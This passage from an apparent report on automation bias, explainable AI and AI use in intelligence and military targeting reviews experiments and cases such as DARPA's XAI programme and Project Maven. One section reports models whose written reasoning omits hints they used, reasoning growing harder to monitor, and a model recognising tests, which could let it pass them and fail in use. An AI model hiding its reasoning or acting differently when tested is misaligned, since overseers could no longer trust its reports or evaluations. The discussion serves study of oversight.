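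The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds examined, which would make aversion far more common than over-reliance. That figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 such rounds for cadets. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would have had about 524 easier rounds with advice, whether or not the AI contradicted them. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were already right and had no reason to change their answer when the AI agreed. Correcting this would probably widen the gap in over-reliance, because the cadets gave more correct first answers that wrong advice could overturn.

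### When people and machines do worse together

An agency also needs to know whether a person with a machine does better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks scored on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

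People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, so in the average experiment it would have been more accurate to give the better one the whole task.

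Much depended on which one that was. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

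The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, and the experimenters used the same procedure for each. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also recognise when the machine is wrong, whereas people who are bad at it overrule the machine when it is right. The person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems the researchers examined.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations showed a small gain that was not clearly different from zero. Analysts do both kinds of work, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a launcher and drafting assessments.

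The result is a problem for agencies that count on a human in the loop to improve accuracy. In a task such as searching satellite pictures for missile sites, where a program may do better than a person, an analyst who makes the final decision on every picture could reduce accuracy. She might help more by doing a part of the job that she does better than the program, such as working out why a site is there. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance like this, too few to show whether it helps. An agency may still want a person to decide for legal reasons or so that someone is accountable.

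These experiments mostly predate today's language models, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. This time, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI by itself, so the estimate of the loss rests on much less evidence than the estimate of the gain. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

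### Doctors and language models

Doctors are a useful comparison for analysts, because they too must judge from incomplete and sometimes misleading evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

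When a suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 20 per cent of the mammograms correctly, down from 80 per cent. The very experienced were less affected, falling from 82 to 46 per cent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably this refers to the odds), while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. This would count as evidence for the Defense Science Board's fear of over-trust, since people accepted errors that they would have avoided unaided.

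Doctors have responded in different ways to language models, which give reasons as well as an answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those with only the usual reference works scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model missed most of the benefit it could have given them.

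Other results are less one-sided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians tended to follow a language model even when it was wrong. Apparently, doctors can ignore a model's good advice in one setting and accept its bad advice in another.

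Doctors may use machine advice differently in a working clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they would catch an error. A doctor can accept a wrong suggestion and put it in her own words, and a few such cases would hardly change the notes as a whole.

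A language model's fluent, confident prose could plausibly make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this concern but identifies no study that tested it directly. The nearest evidence is about understanding, and comes from recent work cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that look for flaws in software. In that work, people who had fluent assistance felt they understood a subject well but learned the least.

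The usual experiments measure reliance by whether people change their answers, so they are poorly designed to detect problems caused by a model that tends to agree with its users. If an analyst suspects that a mobilisation is only an exercise and the model agrees, she keeps her answer, but she may become more confident and stop looking for evidence against it.

### When people reject good advice

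In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own mistaken judgement. Psychologists call such rejection "algorithm aversion". Horowitz and Kahn cite experiments in which people wrongly avoided algorithms after seeing them err, and other research in which people distrusted a normally very reliable system after it failed.

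These findings are compatible with automation bias, because the two tend to arise in different conditions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People have little reason to check a machine that is nearly always right, but they have a reason to ignore it if it is often visibly wrong. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common cause of such neglect. In Skitka's simulator, the students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer commission errors, although they may have thought so because they caught its failures.

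*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, finds that people grow complacent about a machine when other tasks compete for their attention. The practice scores in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggest that people who doubt their own ability rely on advice more. Confident people, however, may dismiss advice they need.

An intelligence agency could face both problems at once. In the earlier example of a warning system for a rare attack, only 4 per cent of the alarms were real, so the analyst who receives them might stop taking them seriously. If the same analyst uses a language model whose summaries are right 99 times in 100, she may stop opening the originals. A general instruction to trust machines either more or less would make one of these problems worse.

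An automated aid's false alarms don't always harm people's performance more than its misses do. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018) reports a simulated baggage-screening task in which some people used an aid prone to false alarms and others used one prone to misses. People responded faster to real threats with the aid prone to misses, but the study found no general difference between the effects of the two kinds of error on speed or accuracy.

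### From the laboratory to an agency

Most participants in these experiments had little at stake. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and the cadets volunteered for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course. An analyst's mistake can lead to deaths and damage her career, which might make her check more carefully. But she might check less carefully if she expects more blame for ignoring a machine's warning than for passing on a false one. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can also instruct people, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, and that the resulting errors are not due to the operator's bias.

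The experimenters also made their machines err far more often than an agency would tolerate. The cockpit aid erred on 12 of 100 events, the radiologists' supposed AI on 12 of its last 40 suggestions, and the adviser in the aircraft task about half the time. Frequent errors give researchers enough cases to count. If steady accuracy lowers people's guard, an analyst who meets one error in a thousand items might be less likely to catch it than the participants.

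An aircraft in a picture is either friendly or hostile, and the experimenter knows which. An analyst who judges a government's intentions may never learn whether she was right, so she has less chance to find out when to trust the machine. But unlike the participants, she can take more than ten seconds, telephone a colleague or ask for another photograph, and several people normally read her draft.

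Skitka tested a simple version of that last safeguard by assigning 144 students to fly the simulator alone or in pairs, with the second student helping to watch for events while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students who flew alone. The second student saw the same prompts from the aid and was busy with other work, much like a supervisor who reads a machine's summary between meetings. A reviewer who starts from the original documents might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

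### Remedies

The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Skitka told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and others that they must. She taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and also told them to check.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students may check the aid | 3.84 |
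| Students must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Students learn about both errors and must check | 2.59 |

Only the teaching about errors made a statistically clear difference. It cut the share of wrong instructions that students followed from 64 to 43 per cent but did not reduce omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect on either kind of error. Long practice with a machine may not help much either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice can't overcome it.

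Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. An analyst could write down what she thinks an intercepted call means before opening the program's summary, so that she has her own view to compare with it. But she has to read the original first, which takes up the time the program was supposed to save, so she might do this only for the judgements that matter most. The remedy is also incomplete, since everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before receiving advice and some still abandoned a right answer for a wrong one.

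Showing people how confident the machine is, which is meant to help them calibrate their trust, made no significant difference to performance across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in 2024. Skitka's students did use reliability figures sensibly in the written scenarios, where they saw the conflicting evidence side by side and had no other task. A confidence figure does not require people to think critically about an output or verify it independently. Kahn and colleagues cite *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, for the finding that the most effective designs make people do both.

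Agencies could also plant known errors among a machine's outputs to keep analysts alert and measure how many errors they catch. The experiments described here used planted errors to measure reliance, so their results don't show whether planting errors regularly would reduce it. A planted error that reached a real intelligence report could mislead a policymaker, so an agency would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before releasing anything.

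Holding people responsible for the result has had mixed success. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that had not been there. An agency that wants to know whether an analyst checked a machine's warning should therefore record which documents she opened rather than rely on her memory.

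## Studies of whether explanations help people catch errors

An analyst might catch more of a machine's errors if she could see how it reached its answers. That was the idea behind *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a call for research proposals that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, posted on 10 August 2016. Its first example of a person who needs explanations is an intelligence analyst who has to understand why an algorithm, after searching a mass of data, recommended some activity for further investigation.

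The call lists several tasks that explanations should make easier for the analyst. She must weed out the false alarms that such algorithms often raise, notice when the algorithms drift, or become less accurate as the world changes, and decide whether each recommended item supports or contradicts the hypotheses she is weighing.

### Accuracy against explainability

Early AI programs applied human-written rules, so they could list the steps behind their answers. But they were expensive to build and failed in situations that did not fit the rules. Programs that learn from examples worked better, but people could not follow their workings in the same way. Like Ilachinski, DARPA therefore saw "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. A decision tree, which works through a series of questions such as whether a ship has switched off its tracking signal, is easy to follow but often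 less accurate than a deep network with millions of parameters.

The evidence for this trade-off was thin. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for prospective applicants, plotted the main techniques by accuracy and explainability the day after the call appeared. The slides label the explainability "notional", so the positions on the chart are illustrations, not measurements.

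DARPA proposed three routes to better explanations. The first, "deep explanation", changes the deep network itself so that it learns features people recognise or produces a reason along with its answer. For example, engineers might train a second network to describe in words what marks a vehicle in a photograph as a missile launcher. The second uses models simple enough to read, such as a short list of if-then rules, and tries to make them more accurate. The third, "model induction", treats the original model as a black box. Engineers vary the input, watch how the output changes, and fit a simpler model to the results. This works on almost any system, including one whose supplier keeps its workings secret.

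### Explaining one flagged message

An invented example shows how model induction works. A program that screens intercepted messages gives "Bring the cake to the bridge on Friday" a threat score of 90 out of 100. To explain the score, engineers delete "cake", "bridge" and "Friday" in every combination and have the program score each version. They then find the simple sum that best fits all eight scores. It starts at 6 and adds 4 points for "cake", 40 for "bridge" and 30 for "Friday".

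| Words left in | Program's score | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| cake, bridge, Friday | 90 | 80 |
| bridge, Friday | 86 | 76 |
| cake, bridge | 40 | 50 |
| cake, Friday | 30 | 40 |
| bridge | 36 | 46 |
| Friday | 26 | 36 |
| cake | 20 | 10 |
| none of the three | 16 | 6 |

The analyst sees "bridge" and "Friday" highlighted, with "bridge" in the stronger colour. This explanation is roughly right, but its sum is off by 10 points every time because it leaves out the interaction between the two words. "Bridge" adds only 20 points to a message without "Friday" and 60 to a message with it, so the program reacts mainly to the combination of a place and a day. LIME, a well-known method of this kind from 2016, gives more weight to versions close to the original message, which makes the explanation more accurate for that message but less accurate for others.

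Even with a perfect explanation of the score, the analyst would know only which words raised it. She would still have to read the rest of the conversation to find out whether the sender is planning an attack.

### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA's explainable AI programme ran for four years from May 2017, with 11 teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha describe the planned tests in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. People would do a task with explanations, without them, with partial explanations, and with a conventional system that did not provide explanations. The researchers would measure people's satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

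These measures can conflict, since a person can like an explanation that leads her to accept a mistake. Identifying errors is most of the job for an analyst who receives a hundred false alarms a year, but the programme's early plans did not give it much weight. Gunning's slides list identifying and correcting errors under "Extra Credit".

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the programme's managers and its evaluator, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest took part unsupervised, for example through Amazon's marketplace for online piecework. The programme's leaders originally planned to test every system on common problems, but dropped the plan because they thought they would learn more by trying many approaches in many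 fields. That may have been sensible for research, but it means nobody can rank the methods or say how many more errors people caught with explanations across the programme as a whole.

The retrospective reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could cancel the benefit. Some teams found explanations most useful when the AI was wrong, which is the result an intelligence agency would hope for. The retrospective also highlights a finding from the University of California, Berkeley, that people trusted a system more when it could take their advice as well as explain itself, though more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable.

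The psychology team could not build the computer model DARPA had asked for, which was meant to predict which explanations would work. The programme's leaders concluded that no single method of explanation suits everyone, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague and to a patient. They also found evidence against the programme's starting assumption that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Training a system to give reasons sometimes made it more accurate, apparently because the reasons gave it more to learn from.

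Despite its gaps, the programme tested explanations on people far more than was usual. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found 18,254 papers that used explainable AI terms. Only 128, or 0.7 per cent, reported any study with human participants. Most claims that a method makes AI understandable therefore rest on the judgement of the people who built it.

### Explanations that persuade

Several early experiments seemed to show that explanations help people decide. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was much better at the task than the people were. In one, people spotted fake reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI and its explanations 75 per cent. The explanations might have helped people think, or just persuaded them to follow the more accurate AI.

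To separate the two, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, and most also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument.

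On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either alone. When they also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On both the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

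For the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see the AI's mistakes on the books, so they learned to ignore it. These participants found out after every question whether they had been right, which analysts seldom do.

The researchers also tried explanations written by a person, which argued for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of the people who saw these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. On the law questions, the figures were 63 and 45 per cent. But the people who saw the explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. An agency that chose software by asking its analysts which explanations they found helpful could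 easily pay for a feature that doesn't help them catch errors.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a language model's answers. They gave 308 people hard yes-or-no or either-or questions on general knowledge, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with or without a paragraph of explanation and with or without links to three sources. The table shows how often people agreed with the model:

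| What came with the answer | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When shown only an answer, people agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The changes down each column are more informative. An explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

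The best design depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment it was right half the time, and people with sources alone did best, at about 53 per cent correct, against 48 per cent with an explanation alone. If people responded the same way to a model that was right nine times in ten, those with an explanation alone would get 72 per cent correct and those with sources alone 69. People with both would score highest, at 74 per cent, but they would accept 77 per cent of the model's errors, compared with 68 per cent for people with sources alone. An agency that wanted the most correct answers would therefore choose a different design from one that wanted to avoid accepting even a single false report of an attack.

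Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Some of the benefit must have come from those who did, since 45 people wrote that they had rejected an answer because the linked page contradicted it. The pages were real and mostly accurate, though, whereas analysts often work with sources that an adversary may have planted.

### Explanations that make checking easier

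Three of the 12 wrong explanations in that experiment contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil more than two thirds of South America's population, but its own figures were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with the answer 70 per cent of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. The result depends heavily on those three questions, but it fits a broader theory about which explanations work.

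*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only so far as it lets the person check the answer, and that it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes the machine's reasoning. For example, if a program's answer is that a maze has a way out, a person without an explanation can check this only by solving the maze herself. If the program draws the route, she can see in seconds whether it goes through a wall. When a program labels a review as fake and highlights the words that led to that label, the highlighting doesn't give her a similar way to check the answer.

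Fok lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. People with the AI also did better than either alone in three of the other 24, where the explanation did not make the answer checkable, but they did so without the explanations too. The pattern is striking, but Fok decided which explanations made answers checkable after the results were known, so borderline cases could easily have been classified to suit the theory.

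A better test varies how easy it is to check the AI's answer and measures whether people catch more errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this kind with mazes and 731 people. The AI named an exit and was wrong in a fifth of the mazes. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its route, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers.

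Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a choice about effort. In a small maze, solving the puzzle takes little more work than checking the AI's route, so the route saves little effort. In a large maze, checking is much quicker than solving. Their other experiments support this account. People accepted more errors when the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to follow, than when it drew a line. They accepted fewer errors when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

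This limits how widely the results of Bansal and colleagues apply but doesn't contradict them, because checking the explanation of a short review takes about as long as reading the review. Agencies could apply the finding by using software that links each claim in a summary of a 60-page interrogation report to the sentence it came from, so that an analyst can check the claim in ten seconds instead of an hour. The comparison with mazes is limited, however, because a wrong route visibly crosses a wall, while no sentence in an intercepted call proves that a government has decided to invade.

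### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model will explain any answer when asked. But it generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, and the explanation need not describe what produced the answer. Kim and colleagues created the explanations for their experiment by asking ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a paragraph each time. On a scale of one to seven, participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.5 on average for both right and wrong answers.

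A model can give a correct answer and then explain it with a valid method that it did not use. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced the calculations inside one of those models as it added 36 and 59. One set of calculations approximated the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the six and the nine and carrying the one.

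Newer reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This is more promising than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses the working as it composes the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how much the working leaves out. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent.

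An analyst can unintentionally give such a hint by mentioning her own view when she asks for an assessment. If the model agrees because of her remark, its written reasoning may not reveal that.

The test may make the written reasoning look worse than it is. A model can use a simple hint without writing out any reasoning, so it had little need to mention the hint. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported an experiment with hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing. Their reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hint. Written reasoning therefore seems most informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it, and least informative about influences that can change the answer without any reasoning, such as flattery or a leading question.

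A model's written reasoning may become less informative as models improve, since a more capable model can do more without writing it down. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. A developer has little reason to exaggerate such a problem in its own product. If an agency tests how informative one model's reasoning is, the result may not hold for the next model it buys.

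### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal calculations instead of what it writes, as Anthropic did with the addition. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to an idea, such as a city or a rhyme, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the answer changes as expected. This gives stronger evidence than the model's own account because it tests whether the pattern affects the answer.

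Tracing a model's internal computation is slow and incomplete. In spring 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that a person needed several hours to understand how the model handled even a prompt of a few dozen words. A Google DeepMind team reported the same spring that a popular technique for finding patterns inside models had done worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and gave the technique a lower priority. Tools may have improved since, but an analyst on a deadline can't wait for a laboratory to trace how a model produced each sentence of a summary.

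The methods suit the people who decide whether to use a model, because they can spend weeks on the assessment. Anthropic used them in 2025 to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and found internal patterns associated with recognising that a situation was a test. This matters because a model that behaves differently in tests could pass them and still fail in use.

### Explanation or track record

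This work has produced two views of what agencies should require. One is that nobody should rely on a system that can't give its reasons. DARPA took this view in 2016, when it called explainable AI "essential". The other is that reasons are a poor guide, and that agencies should ask how often the system has been right in similar cases and whether its claims can be traced to sources that a person can read.

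Bansal and colleagues mention a case that favours the first view. A medical model had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors could read the model, and this rule made them suspicious. Tests on the hospital's own records would not have exposed the problem, because patients with asthma really had died less often, probably because doctors had treated them more intensively. If the hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it might have sent home the patients most in need of care. A program that rates mobilisations could learn an equally misleading rule from past crises and still score well when tested on them.

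But the doctors were examining the whole model, with time to think, before anyone used it. Fok also draws this distinction, and limits the criticism of explanations to decisions about single cases. In most of the disappointing experiments, a person sees one answer with one explanation and has to accept or reject it, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. An agency could insist that engineers and experts be able to examine a model before approving it, and still give analysts links to documents instead of paragraphs of reasoning.

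Supporters of the second view can also point to how analysts treat human sources. An analyst does not know how an informant's memory works, but she knows how often he has been right and whether anyone else confirms his story. But she would also ask how he came to know it. When a language model summarises documents, a link to the source passage answers that question. When a classifier flags a phone because its owner travels like a courier, there is no passage to link to, so the analyst has only the score and its measured error rate. She does not have a reliable error rate either for a kind of attack that has never happened. An explanation might then be the only thing left to examine, even if it is weak evidence.

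Under ODNI's rules on sources, an analyst can cite an intercepted call as evidence, but not a model's explanation of why it classified the call as genuine. At best, she can use the explanation to decide where to look for evidence.

An experiment could settle many of the remaining questions. Analysts would receive draft assessments on realistic cases, some with planted errors, and would have an hour to decide what to pass on. One group would get the draft alone, another the draft with the model's reasoning, a third the draft with links to the exact source passages, and a fourth the draft with both. The researchers would count the errors each group caught, the sound judgements it struck out, and the time it took. Agencies would have grounds to require the model's reasoning if it helped analysts catch errors they missed with the links alone, but would do better to leave it out if it mainly led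 analysts to approve more drafts, whether or not the drafts were correct.

The result would probably depend on the kind of error. Links to the sources should help an analyst catch an invented meeting or a misquoted general, because the passage would be missing or would read differently. Links can't reveal that the model never opened a document, but a record of which files the software had searched might, if it showed the analyst that all the reports in Persian were missing.

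## Reports from agencies and armed forces that use AI

Experiments on students, cadets and online workers can only suggest how analysts behave at work. Agencies seldom let outsiders watch, so public evidence about how they use AI comes from official statements, a British interview study, and journalism that relies mostly on unnamed sources. Officials choose which successes to announce. Employees who talk to reporters without permission often do so because something has gone wrong, and outsiders can rarely check their accounts against documents. People who give authorised interviews can describe how they usually work, but not the secret cases in which that work mattered most.

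Official announcements and leaks together can give a badly wrong idea of how often AI fails. Suppose an agency relies on AI for 1,000 judgements, and 50 of them turn out badly. If officials announce ten successes and leakers reveal five failures, the public hears of 15 cases, a third of them failures, although the true failure rate is 5 per cent. With more announcements and fewer leaks, the same AI would look safer than it is.

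### What British officials said

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, asked British officials how intelligence that comes partly from AI should reach ministers. They did the study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, on commission from the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces all-source assessments for the government, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups, mainly analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise with 16 senior officials.

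In the process they describe, AI can contribute when an agency collects material or when all-source analysts study it. In both cases the analysts remain responsible for the judgement. They have to find out how often the model is wrong, compare its output with other evidence, and express the result in the standard British terms for probability and confidence. Ministers take those terms largely on trust. One participant said a report has "gone wrong" if it requires any skill or interpretation from its reader.

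This partly answers Weinbaum's question about what happens when an analyst disagrees with a computer's output. The analyst decides how much weight to give the output. But the study does not say whether ministers would learn of the disagreement.

Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts simplify the technical details in steps. An analyst would start with several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and reduce them to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. She would then combine those two into a single rating of statistical confidence, which would help her choose the words in the final report. The record of consistency needs regular updating, because in one study they cite, 91 per cent of models got worse as the data they were used on became less like their training data.

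A single rating is easy to read, but it can hide a difference that matters for warning. Imagine two programs that each screen 1,000 messages, of which 100 are important:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Important messages flagged, out of 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Harmless messages flagged, out of 900 | 10 | 90 |
| Share of all messages sorted correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flagged messages that are important | 50% | 50% |
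| Share of unflagged messages that are important | 9% | 1% |

The programs are equally accurate, and a message that either one flags is equally likely to be important. But a lack of alarms should reassure a minister only if it comes from program B. The proposal partly allows for this, since analysts would still see the detailed measures and ministers could ask for a technical annex, but a minister who doesn't know about the difference is unlikely to ask for one.

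In the exercise, the senior officials had to make decisions about a threat to an election, using results from an imaginary but plausible classifier. They scrutinised these results much more than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why, and they wanted confirmation from sources that a person could interpret. Most considered the output a reason to investigate further, but not enough for a high-stakes decision. One official knew too little about AI to feel confident making any decision. The officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it.

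These officials seem more likely to trust AI too little than too much. But their caution was reasonable, because the classifier had no track record. The researchers also acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know they are being observed. The officials knew, too, that the intelligence came from AI. Participants in the study generally thought final reports would seldom need to say more than that analysts had used AI, and might not need to mention minor uses. Officials who are suspicious of AI in an exercise may therefore accept its output in a normal report without noticing that it came from AI.

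The study's participants also worried about doing without AI. One said that an agency unable to search its growing volume of data risked an "intelligence failure". Hughes and colleagues agree that AI could help analysts consult more sources, but they warn that it might search the same body of data repeatedly and miss other sources. Checking its output by hand could also use up the time it saved.

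The study is good evidence of what British officials thought in 2023. It is unclassified, so it does not say how much the agencies were using AI. It excludes tampering by adversaries and decisions in the field, and it does not report whether a minister has ever acted on an AI's mistake.

### Project Maven

More is publicly known about Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage.

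Maven's first product recognised objects in drone video. The team sent it to the Middle East that December, and within a week it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. International Business Times UK reports that analysts helped the program improve by correcting it when it mislabelled something.

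A figure of 80 per cent doesn't show whether the program mostly missed objects or mostly reported objects that weren't there. In other tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time. The tests may have used different tasks, so the lower figure doesn't show that the software got worse, but it does suggest that people should check the labels. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when people alone were more accurate than AI alone, the two together did better than either.

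By 2020 the corps was using AI to suggest targets as well as label them. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite pictures and picked out a disused tank. After soldiers confirmed that it was right, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

The current version, Maven Smart System, combines many kinds of intelligence on one map. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. AI models draw a yellow box around each possible target in a satellite picture or video, and an analyst checks the label. A user can then select the target, compare the weapons within range and order the strike from the same screen. People therefore have at least two chances to stop a mistake, when they check the label and when they order the strike.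 But the second check adds little if the person ordering the strike relies on the analyst's.

The most impressive published result comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. A targeting team of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But this compares exercises with a war, and the staff numbers don't show how many targets either team got wrong.

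CSIS goes further and claims that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement. Its evidence for speed is much stronger than its evidence for quality, because it gives no error rate for either the old or the new method. The explainer also relies partly on unpublished papers from Palantir, which builds Maven Smart System and has an interest in the system's reputation.

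Still, the saving in time is plausible. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said that his staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If software halved the time they spent gathering data, they could spend about 17 times as long on analysis. Advocates of AI promised this benefit in 2016, but an agency gets it only if its analysts use the spare time to think, and commanders may prefer to ask for more targets.

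### The strike on the school in Minab

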